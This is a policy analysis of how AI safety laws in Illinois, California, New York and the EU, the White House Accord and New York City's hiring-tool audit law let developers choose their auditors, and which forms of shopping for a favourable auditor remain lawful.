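The laws passed so far leave the routine choice of assessor to the developer, though each regime blocks some ways of obtaining a favourable opinion. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, while California will regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. New York State relies on disclosure. The European Union expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, but excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

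### Illinois: an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they have met these duties. The audit does not have to cover their separate duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

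Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest", which would presumably include shares but might not include a business partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic. The law also does not cap an auditor's income from one client, require a cooling-off period or explicitly ban consulting for the developer. But the auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

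The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This is better than access that each assessor has to negotiate. But the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause also doesn't mention staff interviews, which METR wants developers to allow in private.

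The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The law does not set a level of assurance, but the description of methods and information should help readers work it out. The words "substantially" and "material" leave an auditor room to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

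This is what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, and it does not establish whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework allows a developer to release a model that could help make biological weapons, as long as the developer monitors users. The auditor would check that the monitoring took place, but would not have to judge whether it was a sufficient safeguard. The law could even encourage weak frameworks, because a developer that commits to less can comply more easily. However, the developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see if it weakened its commitments.

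### What happens to an Illinois audit report

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing what they conceal. If the agency or the Attorney General asks to see the report, the law gives them access "with redactions", so the Attorney General may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the evidence that the auditor found most important. However, Illinois has exempted unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some of them.

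A developer does not have to withdraw a model after a bad report. But if it breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. That maximum is also about the price of the cheapest AAL-2 audit, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than one that hired a thorough auditor.

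A developer could still avoid a bad report by replacing its auditor before the report is delivered. For example, if an auditor warned in June that it had found a material deviation, the developer could end the contract and hire another firm, which might finish in December with a favourable conclusion. The developer would have had its yearly audit, and the 30-day deadline would never have started for the first auditor. SB 315 has no equivalent of Item 304, the American rule that makes listed companies disclose a change of auditor.

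Developers can also try out auditors before audits become compulsory. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit to find and fix problems in advance, and a company that did so in good faith would be safer. But the duty to publish applies only to the compulsory audits, so a developer could commission trial audits from three firms in 2027, keep all three reports private, and hire the most lenient firm in 2028.

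SB 315's most promising safeguard against shopping for favourable assessors is a general ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that advertised one favourable opinion while hiding two rejections of the same safety case might be breaking this ban, though no court has yet decided the question. The developer could argue that it never claimed to have asked only one assessor, and that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence.

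### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designation.

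According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO. One that does can choose among the designated organisations and pay market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant is operationally or managerially dependent on the companies it assesses, whether those companies control its conclusions, and how it manages financial conflicts. METR might have trouble on the first point if an official regarded its need for access to unreleased models as operational dependence, but the law does not settle whether that counts.

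The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It needs their knowledge, but this means that some of the companies being assessed will help decide who qualifies as an assessor. The agency can suspend or end a designation, and must write procedures that account for conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance. It does not have to list the companies it assessed or its conclusions, so the reports alone would not show whether an IVO had approved every company it assessed.

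Lawmakers removed the strongest reward for obtaining a certificate. In an early draft described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would have been a defence against lawsuits over harm from the model. A later draft only made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This largely meets the earlier objection to giving certified developers legal protection. A favourable audit could still help a developer in court, so developers have some reason to shop for one.

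The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone offering or conducting a "covered" audit in California must be registered. A covered audit examines controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish would probably qualify, but reviewing whether a safety case is convincing might not. Much of the work described in earlier sections could therefore fall outside the law.

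AB 1405's conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Under the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must turn down a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself. The words "business" and "other" could cover both Accenture's partnership and an assessor's reliance on access. Auditors also may not judge their own work, which would keep Goodfire from auditing monitoring that it had helped OpenAI build.

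A person who had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit cannot help audit it for 12 months after leaving. The rule is weaker for auditors who move to the company. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the signed law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while working on the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession instead.

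AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe what it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access, which many published AI assessments do not do. But the auditor gives this report to the company it audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A developer could commission three audits and publish only the most favourable one. Readers would then see the gaps reported in that audit but not the conclusions of the other two.

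The registry does not solve this problem because it lists auditors, whereas the register proposed earlier would list assessments. The website will show each auditor's registration number, certifications and standard procedures, but not whom it has audited. People can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond or put things right. The law also protects an auditor's employees who report that their firm is breaking the rules, which could expose deliberate leniency that nobody outside the firm would notice.

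### New York State: disclosure without an audit

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Unlike SB 315, it does not require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. New York amended the law after passing it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version as sharing a template with the laws of California and Illinois.

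Under that template, developers have to disclose how they use outside assessors. In the Illinois text, for example, a developer's framework must describe its approach to third-party assessment, and a report published with each new model must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. Without an audit requirement, a developer could comply by reporting that it used none. A developer that used several would have to disclose their involvement, but its short summary would not have to mention that two of them objected.

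### The European Union: outside evaluation with a way out

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission in another way that it complies.

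Developers that follow the Code must test these models and also appoint qualified independent evaluators to test them. The developer chooses the evaluators. They count as independent if they do not depend on the developer for finance, operations or management, and the developer does not control their conclusions. To be qualified, they need expertise in the risk and in model testing, adequate security, and an agreement to protect the developer's confidential information.

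A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

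The second exemption is understandable given the shortage of assessors, but it also lets a developer avoid strict ones. If the developer offered little time and demanded broad control over publication, the assessors most likely to object might decline. The developer could then accurately report that nobody suitable had accepted. An assessor that refused the confidentiality terms might not count as qualified.

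The Code partly guards against shopping for favourable evaluators by requiring the developer to explain its decisions in a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must justify relying on an exemption if it used no outside evaluator, and if it did use one, it must explain how the evaluator's qualifications supported the choice. None of the American state laws requires that explanation. The AI Office also receives the available evaluation reports, while the public may get only a summary of the developer's own report.

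The European Commission can also bypass the developer's choice of evaluator. If it lacks the information it needs, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand technical access, and can ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a lenient evaluator therefore runs some risk that a second evaluator it did not choose will examine the same model. How much this deters shopping depends on how often the Commission uses the power.

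### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check whether their safeguards work. The one-page agreement is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

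Each company picks its own assessor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. A company could therefore influence both who examines it and what the examiner looks for.

Under the Accord's most useful provision, an independent committee of each company's board is supposed to receive findings from both the outside assessor and an internal oversight team, and to make sure that the company fixes the problems. This would make it harder for managers to hide a bad report from directors. They could still keep it from everyone else, because the Accord's four layers of oversight do not include publication.

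The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, though developers would typically still choose which one. It is still a bill, and if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

If it did pass, it could change how developers comply in Illinois. Under SB 315, the state can let developers follow a federal law instead if that law requires substantially equivalent or stricter independent audits and meets several other conditions. Even if the federal law didn't meet those conditions, Congress could override the state law in other ways.

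### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already has compulsory audits by auditors that companies choose. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain software to score or rank job applicants. The employer must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For example, if it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8.

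Auditors may take fees, but they cannot have helped develop or use the tool, and cannot have a direct financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, and concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of audits. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. After industry lobbying, the city had defined the tools so narrowly that most companies considered theirs exempt.

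In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that they and 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%. The others may not have broken the law, because an employer that does not use a covered tool has nothing to publish. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. An outsider also could not identify an employer that commissioned an audit, disliked the result, and then decided that its tool was exempt.

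New York City did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department mostly waited for complaints before acting, and it received only two in two years. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

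A frontier AI law should be easier to enforce in one respect, because missing audit reports would be easier to notice. Thousands of New York employers could decide for themselves whether their software was covered, but few companies will exceed the Illinois thresholds. Illinois will also publish a list of companies that have filed the required disclosure statement, which anyone could compare with the audits on the companies' websites. Overly favourable reports would be much harder to detect, and New York's experience gives little reason to expect that complaints will reveal them. Job applicants seldom know how a tool scored them, and the public knows even less about how an auditor decided a borderline question inside an AI company.

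### Which forms of shopping remain lawful

Under every regime described here, the developer chooses the assessor and usually pays for the assessment. None forbids a developer from asking several assessors for their likely views before hiring one, and none requires it to announce that it has replaced its assessor. The regimes differ in how far they let a developer hide a finished report or choose an easier standard. The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act because it is not yet law.

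| Regime | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Who sees the report | What follows a bad one | Shopping that remains lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The state and the public, with redactions | Possible civil penalties | Private trial audits; replacing an auditor before it reports; writing an easy framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The audited company | Nothing automatic | Commissioning several audits and publishing the best; choosing a narrow scope |
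| New York RAISE Act | No | No rule on reports; the developer summarises assessors' involvement | Nothing automatic | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for developers that follow it, with exemptions | The AI Office; perhaps a public summary | The developer must take it into account; the Commission can intervene | Choosing the most lenient qualified evaluator; offering terms that strict ones refuse |
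| White House Accord | Promised, but not enforceable | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem | Any form, including keeping every report private |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly for covered hiring tools | The public, in summary | Nothing under this law | Replacing an auditor; dropping a tool after a bad private audit and auditing another |

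Illinois will have an early chance to close some of these gaps. Its emergency management agency must report to lawmakers by January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins, and may recommend changes to the law. The agency could propose that developers announce when they replace an auditor and that the departing auditor file its own account of why.
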